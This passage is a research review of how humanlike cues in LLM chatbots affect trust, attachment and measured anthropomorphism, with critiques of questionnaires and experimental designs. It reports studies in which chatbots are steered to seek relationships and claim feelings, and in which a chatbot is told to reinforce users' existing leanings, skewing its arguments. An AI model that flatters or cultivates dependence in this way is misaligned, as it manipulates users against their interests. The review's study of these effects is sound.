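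Readers' responses to a cue also depended on the rest of the article. Machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points compared with no cue when the article stressed risks, but did not raise it when the article stressed benefits. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that a cue can reassure people who have just read about risks and is redundant otherwise. In the chat, the article made no detectable difference to the cues' effects, perhaps because participants could judge the chatbot's answers.

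Kai also increased social presence, and people who felt more presence trusted the chatbot more. The researchers calculate that the increase in presence raised trust by 0.26 points. But overall trust was 0.17 points lower for Kai, so the rest of Kai's effect must have been about −0.43 points. Either humanlike design also reduced trust in other ways that outweighed the gain from presence, or the link between presence and trust isn't causal.

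### Health advice and customer service

Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested a much stronger set of cues. They showed 536 people in China a video of an AI presenter giving advice about sleep. One version had a lifelike presenter who gestured, greeted viewers and addressed them directly. The other had a stylized figure that mostly stood still and went straight to the information. Both carried an "AI-generated" label throughout. At set points, viewers pressed one of two buttons to choose the next prerecorded clip, so they did not converse with an LLM.

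The more humanlike presenter raised social presence by roughly 1.1 standard deviations, based on the reported coefficient. The name, emoji and slang in the six-country study raised GPT-4o's humanlikeness by only about 0.17, though the two measures differ. The gap fits Lombard and Xu's view that faces and gestures are stronger cues than words. Cues can evidently have a large effect on people who know that the presenter is an AI, but the experiment had no unlabelled version, so it is unclear whether the label weakened that effect. The humanlike video was also 28 seconds longer and differed in so many other ways that the effect can't be attributed to any one feature.

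It is less clear whether viewers trusted the advice more. Huo and colleagues report no significant direct effect of the presenter on trust in the information (−0.04, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.11), but this figure leaves out any effect that came through viewers' ratings of social presence and the presenter's credibility. Their model also has a significant positive path of 0.20 through those two ratings. Together, these figures suggest some overall gain in trust. The simple difference in trust between the two groups would be the best evidence, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but none of the seven hypotheses concerned it.

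In customer service, a chatbot's ability to solve the problem may matter more than its manner. Hu, Acikgoz and Yu, in *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, distinguish physical and emotional cues from autonomous cues, which suggest that a chatbot can act independently. They drew these three types from consumers' descriptions of humanlike chatbots, then tested them in experiments. Autonomous cues made the chatbot seem more competent and increased customer satisfaction. Emotional cues made it seem warmer but did not increase satisfaction, and physical cues had no significant effect on satisfaction.

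Kadambi and colleagues similarly found that, for Gemini, competence increased trust far more than warmth did. But the benefit of autonomous cues may have little to do with anthropomorphism. A chatbot that can issue a refund by itself is more useful, and customers would probably prefer it even if this didn't make it seem human.

Hu and colleagues also found, in two of their studies, that autonomous cues raised satisfaction less when emotional cues were strong. In the second study, they attributed this to perceived competence, which autonomous cues raised less when the chatbot was also emotional. A bank might reasonably conclude that its chatbot should fix a customer's problem before sympathizing. The finding applies to practical services and may not hold for companion chatbots, although in the Gemini experiment the effect of warmth changed little when the topic was personal.

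### Age, experience and childhood

Older users might rate every chatbot as more humanlike than younger users do, or a particular cue might have a larger effect on them. Designers have a reason to vary cues by age only if a cue's effect differs with age.

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that ratings differ with age, but none that age changes the effect of a cue. They reanalysed part of the data from their 2024 experiment with "I" and a synthetic voice, so this is not an independent replication. The published analysis covers 1,485 American adults, compared with 1,530 in an earlier abstract by Cohn and colleagues.

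Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) scored about 1.5 points, or roughly 0.36 standard deviations, lower than the average of the three older generations on an anthropomorphism scale with a maximum of 25 points. Hearing a voice added only about 0.5 points. Generation Z also considered the system less trustworthy and its answers less accurate.

The voice's effect did not differ significantly between generations, but the experiment was too imprecise to support the abstract's description of the effect as uniform. The reported standard errors imply that the effect on Generation Z would have had to differ from the average by nearly 0.8 points to be significant, which is more than the whole effect of the voice. The experiment could easily have missed a difference even if young adults ignored the voice or responded to it twice as strongly as everyone else.

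Cohn and colleagues suggest that young adults are more sceptical because they have more experience with AI and its errors. The experiment did not measure experience with technology, so this is a guess. A single survey also cannot show whether today's young adults will become less sceptical as they age. Baby Boomers found the system more humanlike than the average participant did but its answers less accurate, so anthropomorphism and trust did not rise together in every age group.

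Silva Luna and colleagues provide more precise evidence about experience. They combined people's attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it into a single score. In the chat, each extra point on this score was associated with 0.48 points more trust and 0.34 points more parasocial interaction. But it changed Kai's effect on parasocial interaction by only −0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.10. People with higher scores therefore seem to respond to a warm, humanlike chatbot about as much as other people do. However, liking AI and knowing about it could have opposite effects that cancel out in the combined score.

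Neither analysis included loneliness, although the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo gives a clear reason to think it could influence the effects. The six-country study of GPT-4o gave only tentative evidence that the effects differ between countries.

Children might respond to cues more strongly than any adult group. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18. Children treated chatbots as friends, teachers and parents, and some explained a chatbot's silence by saying it was tired, hungry or dead. In eight studies, children held two views of the chatbot at once. A child might explain that people had programmed it and then ask about its favourite colour.

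In ten studies, children anthropomorphized characters that were openly nonhuman, including a tree, a lagoon and an emu. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that an LLM's conversation alone can cause anthropomorphism, and that making a chatbot look like a machine may protect children less than designers hope. This is plausible, but the characters were not neutral designs, because children know talking animals from stories and some of the characters had cartoon faces or movements that matched their speech. A better test would put the same conversation in a plain text window with no character.

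The review's conclusions about age are weaker. Jayathilake and Ma report that romantic attachment to chatbots and deliberate abuse of them appeared only among adolescents, but both findings come from one study. Few studies included children under six, most were short, and only three were purely quantitative. The review also excluded studies of adults. It therefore provides good evidence that children anthropomorphize LLM chatbots, but not that they do so more than adults or respond more to any particular cue.

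### Four weeks with a voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants either typed, spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to one with an expressive, engaging voice. At the end, the engaging-voice group scored lower than the typing group, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and 0.03 points on a four-point scale of loneliness.

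These small advantages are hard to interpret because the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed, and heavier users were more dependent at the end. If the voice kept people talking and the extra talk made them more dependent, the adjustment would hide that harm. The reported coefficient for daily use is 0.10 points of dependence. If that is per minute, the extra 1.8 minutes would go with 0.18 points more dependence, more than the voice's apparent benefit.

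The analysis also adjusted for people's earlier dependence. But participants first answered the questions about dependence after a week of use, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the same trial. Any effect the voice had during that week would be missing from the results.

Fang and colleagues write that the benefits of voice were lost with longer daily use. This isn't evidence that the effect of a voice wears off, because the finding is about more minutes per day, not later weeks. Participants also chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming isolated may talk to a chatbot for longer. There was one sign that users respond differently to the same cue. Among people who were already highly dependent on the chatbot after the first week, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those who typed.

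The researchers conclude that a more humanlike design does not necessarily make conversations more emotional, since people disclosed more when they typed. However, the text version was ordinary ChatGPT, which was less humanlike only because it had no voice. About 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Typing may also feel more private than speaking aloud.

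Loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used a chatbot. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell in the control group too, so a fall over time is weak evidence that a chatbot helped.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about change over time, because participants rated the chatbot after every conversation. In the trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

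The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it generated text. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express supposed feelings, claim experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five versions, from strongly relationship-seeking to strongly relationship-avoiding. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding sides on scales from 0 to 100.

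| Rating | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Change in the lead over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | no significant change |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | grew |

A one-session experiment would have found that the warm versions led the cold ones in engagement by 11 points, almost three times their lead after a month. About half of the decline came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people coming to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

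Kirk and colleagues argue that people came to "want" the relationship-seeking chatbot more while "liking" it less, as can happen in addiction. Participants enjoyed it less over time but became more attached to it and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The evidence for a difference in average sadness is strong, but the evidence that the difference grew is weaker. The increase was only just significant (p = 0.045), and most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of them may have been reacting to the end of the study.

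The effects also depended on how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most engaging and created the most attachment. Kadambi and colleagues likewise found that warmth beyond a medium level added little. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at 0.28 on a scale where 0 is Llama's ordinary manner and 1 is the most relationship-seeking version, so many commercial chatbots were already somewhat relationship-seeking.

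Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health, although they came to see the relationship-seeking chatbot as relatively more like a friend than a tool. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is surprising, since a shared history seems important to a relationship.

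The trial also varied the topic. At first, people who discussed emotional subjects found the chatbot more engaging than people who discussed UK policy did, but this difference faded too. They also relied on the chatbot more, and that gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of the gap may come from how the trial measured reliance. The questions asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they acted on its advice, and a conversation about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

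## What do humanlikeness questionnaires measure when the chatbot talks well?

In most experiments so far, researchers judged a cue by how much it raised people's ratings of humanlikeness. Many of the rating scales were designed for robots or for chatbots that talked badly, so a high score may not mean the same thing for an LLM chatbot.

### The questionnaires

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the widely used Godspeed questionnaire in 2009 to measure separately how humanlike, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), people rate anthropomorphism on five-point scales from fake to natural, machinelike to humanlike, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and moving rigidly to moving elegantly. The database entry also notes that the original article reported no test of validity, which is whether a questionnaire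 measures what it is meant to measure.

A text chatbot doesn't move, so researchers replace the last item with one that suits conversation. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, uses "communicates poorly" against "communicates clearly". If an LLM scores 5 for clarity where a clumsy chatbot scores 2, its five-item average is 0.6 points higher even if people see no other difference. By comparison, the most humanlike version of GPT-4o in the six-country study scored only 0.39 points above the least humanlike one, on a single five-point item.

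Psychologists designed mind-perception scales to find out which mental abilities people think something has. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) cites a survey of 2,040 people that found two main dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Such a scale can distinguish a user who thinks a chatbot has plans from one who thinks it can suffer. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) uses seven statements, including "The agent has free will" and "The agent has desires". In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues use a list of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. They ask about particular capacities because, they point out, people find it hard to report what they think an AI system is.

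Researchers developed the idea of social presence to compare media, such as a telephone call and a face-to-face meeting, and social-presence scales ask about the sense of contact. Araujo's participants, for example, said how alone they had felt. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an older experiment with some changes and found that a personal, conversational style still increased social presence, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original. But a user can feel in contact with someone during a chat without having an opinion about whether the chatbot has a mind.

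Many studies measure humanlikeness with a single question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked users to rate their chatbots on a seven-point scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely human-like". The question is quick to answer, but a researcher can't tell whether someone who chose 6 was thinking of the chatbot's grammar, manner or inner life. The scale also assumes that anything less like a machine is more like a human. That made sense when machines wrote stiffly, but in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, people took a lack of knowledge as a sign that they were talking to a human.

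In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026), Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues examined 22 studies of LLM-based chatbots and found that researchers largely agree on defining anthropomorphism as an attribution but measure it in very different ways. Two scales, both called "perceived anthropomorphism", illustrate the difference. A sample item in *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students’ Intention to Use* is a statement that the AI's replies seem natural and not artificial. A sample item in *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* is "I believe this AI thinks and behaves like a human". Someone who knows how an LLM works could easily agree with the first and reject the second.

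### Ratings and free answers in ten countries

The first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used both rating scales and open questions. Between August and October 2024, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Of these, 200 were from the United States and 100 each were from Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and its instructions kept it from claiming to be human or to have emotions.

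Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. They also described in their own words what, if anything, had made them feel they were talking to a human, and what had made them feel they were not. Three of the researchers read a sample of these answers, drew up a list of labels, and added ten qualities from the academic literature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then applied the labels to all the answers.

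| Quality | Rated the chatbot as having it | Mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |
| Conversation flow | no such scale | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | no such scale | 24.4% |
| Response speed | no such scale | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | no such scale | 18.4% |

On the general scale, 68% of respondents called the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike and 25% called it machine-like. Ratings rose with age and then fell, with a peak in the late forties based on the reported coefficients. Frequent and infrequent AI users gave about the same ratings.

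The average humanlikeness rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries by their ratings, so some gap was inevitable, but 0.69 points is nearly twice the effect of the most humanlike design in their second study. People in some countries may simply choose higher numbers on rating scales, so the gap may not mean that Indonesians see GPT-4o as more humanlike than Germans do.

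The percentages for the free answers are rough. When two researchers labelled the same 100 participants' answers, their average agreement beyond chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Gemini's labels matched theirs moderately well, with an average score of 0.53 out of 1. The order of conversation flow and perspective in the table could be wrong. The finding that few participants mentioned consciousness is more reliable, because even if Gemini missed nine mentions out of ten, the true share would be below 5%. The labels also covered complaints, so the 32.1% for conversation flow includes people who thought the conversation flowed badly.

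Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that users judge humanlikeness by how a chatbot writes and responds, while academic scales focus on abstract qualities that users rarely think about. They suggest that people may say a chatbot has a quality such as consciousness because the scale mentions it.

However, the open questions were about cues, meaning what had made the chatbot seem human, while the scales covered what users attributed to it. Users can observe that a conversation flows well, but they can only infer that the chatbot is conscious. Few people asked what made a new colleague seem human would answer that she was conscious, although they would all believe it.

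The other figures show that ratings can be sincere even when the gap is wide. Ninety per cent rated GPT-4o as intelligent, probably sincerely in most cases, but under a tenth mentioned intelligence. People can also fail to mention a quality that affects their judgement. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth either, although warmth made Gemini seem more humanlike in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Some participants may have described warmth in words that Gemini put under another label.

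### Why 75% called the chatbot conscious

The difference between the questions explains why consciousness was missing from the free answers, but not why so many people endorsed it on the scale. There are at least three possible reasons.

The scale may suggest the answer to participants. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), the philosopher Uwe Peters describes "conformist affirmation", in which people say that a chatbot is conscious because this seems to be the expected reply. News reports constantly describe chatbots in psychological terms, and a survey that asks how conscious a chatbot is implies that the question is reasonable. The other ratings support this explanation. The ten scales included feelings and a soul, but no more than 30% of people chose the less human side of any scale. Four minutes of conversation about food seems poor evidence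 of a soul, so many participants probably gave generous ratings on every scale.

Such ratings are also easy to shift. Chen and colleagues showed Americans a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, while another group saw no video. Among 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to LLMs than the other groups did. The researchers found the same with 604 people nine months later. The video may have changed what people believed, or it may have hinted at which answers the researchers wanted.

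The word "conscious" may also mean something different when people apply it to machines. They may call a chatbot "conscious" because it registers and keeps track of what they write, as one might say that a driver is conscious of the car behind. Translation could encourage this, since a word like the Spanish "consciente" often just means "aware".

The best evidence for a change of meaning comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025). In May 2024, they surveyed 825 American adults and defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. When some of these people estimated the probability that AI systems already had it, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16%. So at least half of those who answered thought it very unlikely that AI had consciousness in the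 sense philosophers usually mean.

That survey also differs from the ten-country study in asking for a probability instead of a rating, and in asking about AI systems in general. Its participants had not just had an enjoyable chat with one. Only 200 people in the ten-country study were American, and the United States was in the group of countries with lower humanlikeness ratings. The answer format matters too. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which 67% of 300 Americans attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. "Some level" can include people who thought it barely conscious, so the 67% may be compatible with a median probability of 5%. The 75% for GPT-4o is harder to explain this way, because it counts only people who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

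Finally, people may hold a belief that they don't volunteer, perhaps because they think it sounds foolish or have never put it into words. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious". They include going along with a survey, showing loyalty to an online community, playing along with a fiction, treating the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side, and believing it outright. In his account, people who believe the claim use it in reasoning and decisions, while those only going along with the survey need not. Peters also separates beliefs that people revise in response to contrary evidence from beliefs that they protect against it.

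Researchers could test the three explanations by giving people the same chat and varying the questions. The table shows what each explanation predicts about people who call the chatbot conscious.

| Test | The scale suggests the answer | The word has changed meaning | People hold an unvolunteered belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an implausible item, such as feeling hungry | They rate it highly too | They rate it low | They rate it low |
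| Define consciousness as having experiences and feelings | Ratings stay fairly high | Ratings fall sharply | Ratings stay high |
| Ask whether it would matter to the chatbot if someone deleted it | Answers depend on the wording | Most say no | Most say yes |

It would also help to ask people what they meant by "conscious". The high ratings across all ten scales point towards suggestion, and the low probabilities in the American survey point towards a change of meaning. Both may well be true of the same person. Neither finding rules out sincere belief among a minority, since an average of 16% with a median of 5% means some people gave much higher probabilities. But the 75% is not a sound estimate of the share of users who believe that GPT-4o has feelings.

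### When a humanlike description is accurate

Anthropomorphism is usually defined as attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things, which fits poorly when a chatbot really has the characteristic. It would have been wrong to say that ELIZA understood which detail of a story mattered. But an LLM that picks out a late biopsy result from a user's story and suggests whom to call has responded to what the user wrote, so it is accurate to call it "responsive".

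"Intelligent" is more disputed, because people disagree about whether intelligence requires understanding or experience. If it means solving difficult problems across many subjects, current models are intelligent. A user who rates a model as intelligent may have noticed only that its answers are good, and an engineer who is certain that the model feels nothing could give the same rating.

This is a serious problem for scales that combine different kinds of items. *Why should I use social chatbots?* averages four seven-point ratings: machine-like to human-like, artificial to lifelike, communicating unnaturally to naturally, and having no will of its own to having one. Suppose two users both give a chatbot 4 on the first two ratings. One then gives it 7 for natural communication and 1 for having a will, while the other gives it 4 on both. Both users' ratings average 4, but the first thinks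 the chatbot communicates naturally and has no will, while the second is undecided on all four ratings.

Researchers usually report that the items in such scales are internally consistent, meaning that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. The four-item scale's consistency ranged from 0.77 to about 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. This doesn't show that the items measure anthropomorphism, because they could also go together if people who enjoy a conversation rate everything about it more highly.

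Anthropomorphism scales that include clarity or competence can also give misleading results. A fluent chatbot will score higher on clarity than a clumsy one, and this may look like an increase in anthropomorphism. Such scales will probably correlate with trust as well, because people have good reason to trust a system that gives clear and competent answers. Some of the correlations between humanlikeness and trust in the earlier experiments could have arisen this way, though the single humanlike-to-machinelike items are less susceptible to this problem.

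Responses to a chatbot called HeartBot show how far a humanlikeness score can differ from a user's belief about whether the chatbot is human. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI’s Perception as Human*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 92 American women who had texted with it about heart attacks. It introduced itself as HeartBot but did not say it was an AI. Afterwards, 31 of the women thought they had texted a human and 61 an artificial agent.

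The women rated HeartBot's messages on an adapted Godspeed scale, which replaced the item about movement with one contrasting "adaptive" and "rigid". Those who thought HeartBot was human gave it 5.7 out of 7 on average. Those who knew it was artificial still gave it 4.9, well above the midpoint of 4. The researchers had written the messages by hand, so the women could accurately call them "natural" and "humanlike" without attributing anything to the software.

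Researchers can check an item by asking whether a well-informed person who thinks the chatbot has no inner life could sincerely agree with it. Such a person could agree that the chatbot communicates clearly, adapts to the user or sounds friendly, but not that it has desires or a will of its own. Only agreement with the second kind of item is strong evidence of anthropomorphism. Users can also be wrong about a chatbot's abilities, as when participants in Petrasch and Jucks's study expected one to detect sarcasm about a locked cafeteria. To measure such errors, researchers need to compare what users expect with what the system can do.

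Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, divide the perceived humanlikeness of text chatbots into appearance, capacity and personality. They surveyed 373 people, measuring each category directly, by asking about humanlikeness, and indirectly, by asking about particular qualities. They then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike.

- Appearance split into a general impression and specific humanlike features.
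- Capacity split into feeling and desiring, communicating, choosing, and thinking.
- Personality split into competence, warmth and morality.

The most useful result for studying LLMs is that communicating forms a separate group from feeling and choosing. A researcher can therefore give a chatbot the top score for communication without treating that score as evidence that users think it has desires. The typology would also make it easier to interpret Kadambi and colleagues' finding that competence made Gemini more trusted but not more humanlike, because it scores competence and warmth separately.

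Ischen and colleagues also tested how far the social cues common in customer-service chatbots influence each dimension. This is better than asking whether a cue raises humanlikeness in general, because a portrait could affect the appearance score but not the capacity score, and a single average might hide the difference. Ischen and colleagues recommend using direct and indirect measures together, because judging whether something is like a human differs from attributing particular qualities to it. This is similar to Kim and Sundar's distinction between mindful and mindless anthropomorphism. Factor analysis shows that people answer questions about communication and feelings differently, but researchers still have to decide which answers reflect mistaken attributions.

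*Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* found in a pilot study of three LLM chatbots that automatic scores for humanlike text did not match people's judgements well, so using these scores doesn't avoid the difficulty.

### Behaviour as an alternative

Measuring behaviour seems a promising alternative to questionnaires because participants don't have to interpret a word such as "conscious". It may also reveal reactions that people would deny. In *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues distinguish implicit anthropomorphism, which is fast and intuitive, from explicit anthropomorphism, which follows reflection. They found that social behaviour towards machines was related only to the implicit kind. If the same is true of LLMs, questionnaires could miss the reactions that matter most. Peters notes that studies of how people attribute consciousness to chatbots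 have so far relied on self-report, and suggests measuring how quickly people associate chatbots with words for consciousness.

Stated opinions and behaviour sometimes differ. In the ten-country study, 76% said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used. But in the datasets that Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky analysed, people choosing between pairs of replies slightly favoured the less humanlike one. The two results come from different people doing different tasks, and the difference may again be due to the word "humanlike". Many participants in the ten countries associated it with conversation that flows well, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured tone.

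In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the companion video raised ratings of mental capacity, but the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Describing an LLM as a machine had not lowered ratings of its mind, so a researcher who measured only those ratings would have missed the more useful effect on reliance.

Behavioural measures such as the trust game also have faults. Kleinert and colleagues planned to use the game alongside their closeness scale, but 47.4% of participants sent their partner the maximum amount, and the researchers dropped the analysis because of this ceiling effect. Average winnings were only about €3.50, so even participants who doubted their partner risked little by sending everything.

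The researchers could still have compared the share of people who sent the maximum to a "human" and to an "AI". With 164 and 170 people under the two labels, that comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points. It would have missed a label effect as small as the one they found for closeness. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' version, the AI's stated selfishness was instead a reason to send nothing. In both games the amount sent also reflects generosity and willingness to gamble, so it is an uncertain measure of trust and an even weaker measure of anthropomorphism.

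Message length is another common measure, but how it is scaled can affect the result. To compare languages, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rescaled message length within each country so that the user with the shortest average scored 0 and the user with the longest scored 1. If averages in a country run from 5 to 105 tokens, someone who averages 25 scores 0.20. If one person raises the maximum to 205, the same user scores 0.10. A country with one extreme user therefore counts for less in the combined result, although comparisons between chatbots within that country aren't distorted.

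Social behaviour is also harder to interpret with an LLM than with older computers. In the 1990s, nobody needed to be polite to a computer to make it work, so politeness was a sign that people were applying social rules. Users operate a chatbot by conversing with it, so writing in full sentences, explaining their situation and correcting misunderstandings are sensible ways to get a better answer. Some users say "please" because they think it helps. Like the word "responsive", such behaviour has lost much of its value as evidence.

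Some researchers ask people to report their own behaviour. Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues (2026), in *Gender similarity effects in human-AI interaction*, used answers from 933 people to develop the Behavioral AI Anthropomorphism Scale, which measures how much users return a chatbot's social gestures and adjust to it emotionally. The scale accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation in trust beyond what an ordinary anthropomorphism questionnaire explained.

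This is a modest gain, and it doesn't show that the behaviour causes the trust. People may also misremember how they talk to chatbots, which researchers could check against chat logs. The new scale also overlaps heavily with the ordinary one. Their estimated correlation is about 0.85 after correction for measurement error, the level at which researchers commonly begin to doubt that two scales measure different things.

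The most informative behaviour would be a sacrifice of effort or money that makes little sense unless the chatbot has an inner life. An experimenter could offer people a small payment to insult a chatbot, or let them do a tedious task themselves to spare it the work. Even then, some people would refuse to insult it because they dislike being rude. Others might spare it the work as a precaution, acting as if the chatbot were conscious without judging that it is, which Peters calls acceptance. The experimenter could identify them only by asking for their reasons.

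## How can an experiment separate the effect of a cue from the effect of the conversation?

With a scripted chatbot, an experimenter can change "Your order has shipped" to "Good news, your order has shipped" without changing the rest of the conversation. An LLM's replies aren't written in advance, so the experimenter has to change an instruction instead, and the model may then write every reply differently.

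### Why a cue is hard to isolate

Experimenters often change several cues together, as Huo and colleagues did with their AI presenter's face, gestures and greeting. Subtracting the effect of one cue afterwards doesn't isolate the effect of the others, because the effects don't simply add up. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* illustrates this with Seeger and colleagues' results for emoji. If a set of cues that includes a name raises ratings by 0.4 points, and the name alone raises them by 0.1, the other cues would not necessarily raise them by 0.3 on their own.

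Changing the prompt can also change the length of the replies, even when the experimenter tries to prevent it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had GPT-5.4 argue against an expert recommendation about flood barriers. They gave it the same arguments and answer template for every user and set its randomness to zero. Replies that related the arguments to the user's job or hobbies were still about 21 words longer.

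An instruction about a chatbot's manner can also change the content of its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, told one version of a chatbot to help people feel confident in the choice they already leaned towards. The share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%. This share predicted the chatbot's effect on people's decisions better than flattery did, so a researcher who looked only at tone could have mistaken the effect of the arguments for an effect of flattery.

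Making a chatbot warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is the cause. It tests eight system prompts, some of which reserve warmth for emotional subjects, on 11 benchmarks. Until researchers settle the matter, an experimenter who compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one needs to check that their answers were equally accurate.

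Users' messages also complicate the experiment, because the model responds to them. For example, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that their humanlike version of GPT-4o wrote longer replies, though they had not asked it to. The longer replies may have come from a feedback loop with users' longer messages.

Finally, companies replace the models behind their products. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If someone repeats their experiment on a current chatbot and gets a different result, the difference could come from the change of model or from the later date.

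### Four designs

Researchers have four main ways to deal with these problems. The table shows what each can and can't tell them.

| What differs between groups | What the experiment can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label or name on identical, fixed text | How the cue changes people's reading of the same words | How the cue changes what users write and what the model replies |
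| Only the interface of a live chat | The cue's total effect, including its effect on the conversation | How much of that effect comes through the conversation |
| The prompt in a live chat | The effect of the whole instruction | Which change in the replies caused it |
| The cue and the model's conversational ability | Whether the cue's effect depends on which model is talking | Which difference between the models matters |

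Fixed text gives an experiment the most control. Kleinert and colleagues could isolate the effect of a "human" or "AI" label because people read the same prewritten answers under both. The method also works for some verbal cues. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the warm answers are the neutral ones rewritten with emoji and emotional expressions but the same facts. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (2026) goes further and uses still pictures of a medical chatbot, because free conversations would differ from user to user.

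With a single fixed text, though, the result may depend on a quirk of that text. *CompanionSim* reduced this risk by having participants rate many different conversations. Its statistical models treated both the conversations and the participants as samples from larger populations, so the uncertainty in the results reflects the choice of both.

When only the interface of a live chat differs, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment with response delays, the model has the same instructions in every group. Any later difference between the groups' conversations must come from users' reactions to the cue or from chance. Random assignment makes the estimate of the cue's total effect, including any effect through the conversation, trustworthy even if the conversations differ. A company that renamed its chatbot would see this total effect.

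An experiment can lose the benefit of random assignment if it tries to remove the conversation's contribution by comparing only people who wrote equally long messages. Suppose that talkative people write a lot to any chatbot, while quiet people write a lot only to one called Emma. Among those who wrote long messages, only the Emma group would include quiet people, so the two groups would no longer be similar.

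Changing the prompt in a live chat has the same problem with length. Yazan and colleagues found that personal references and a warm tone each made the chatbot less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Neither effect remained significant when they adjusted for length and readability. They rightly conclude little from this, because the prompts had caused the differences in length and readability, so the adjustment may have removed either a confound or part of the effect itself.

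The researchers could conclude more about the interaction between the two cues. The chatbot with both cues was about as persuasive as the one with neither, and the effect of personal references differed by about 11 points between warm and neutral replies. The references added the same number of words in both tones, so the extra words alone don't easily explain why the references reduced persuasion only when the tone was neutral. In a two-by-two design, a side effect that is equally large in both tones cancels out of this difference, provided it affects people equally in both. The estimate is still uncertain, because with 407 people, the interaction would have had to be somewhat larger for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

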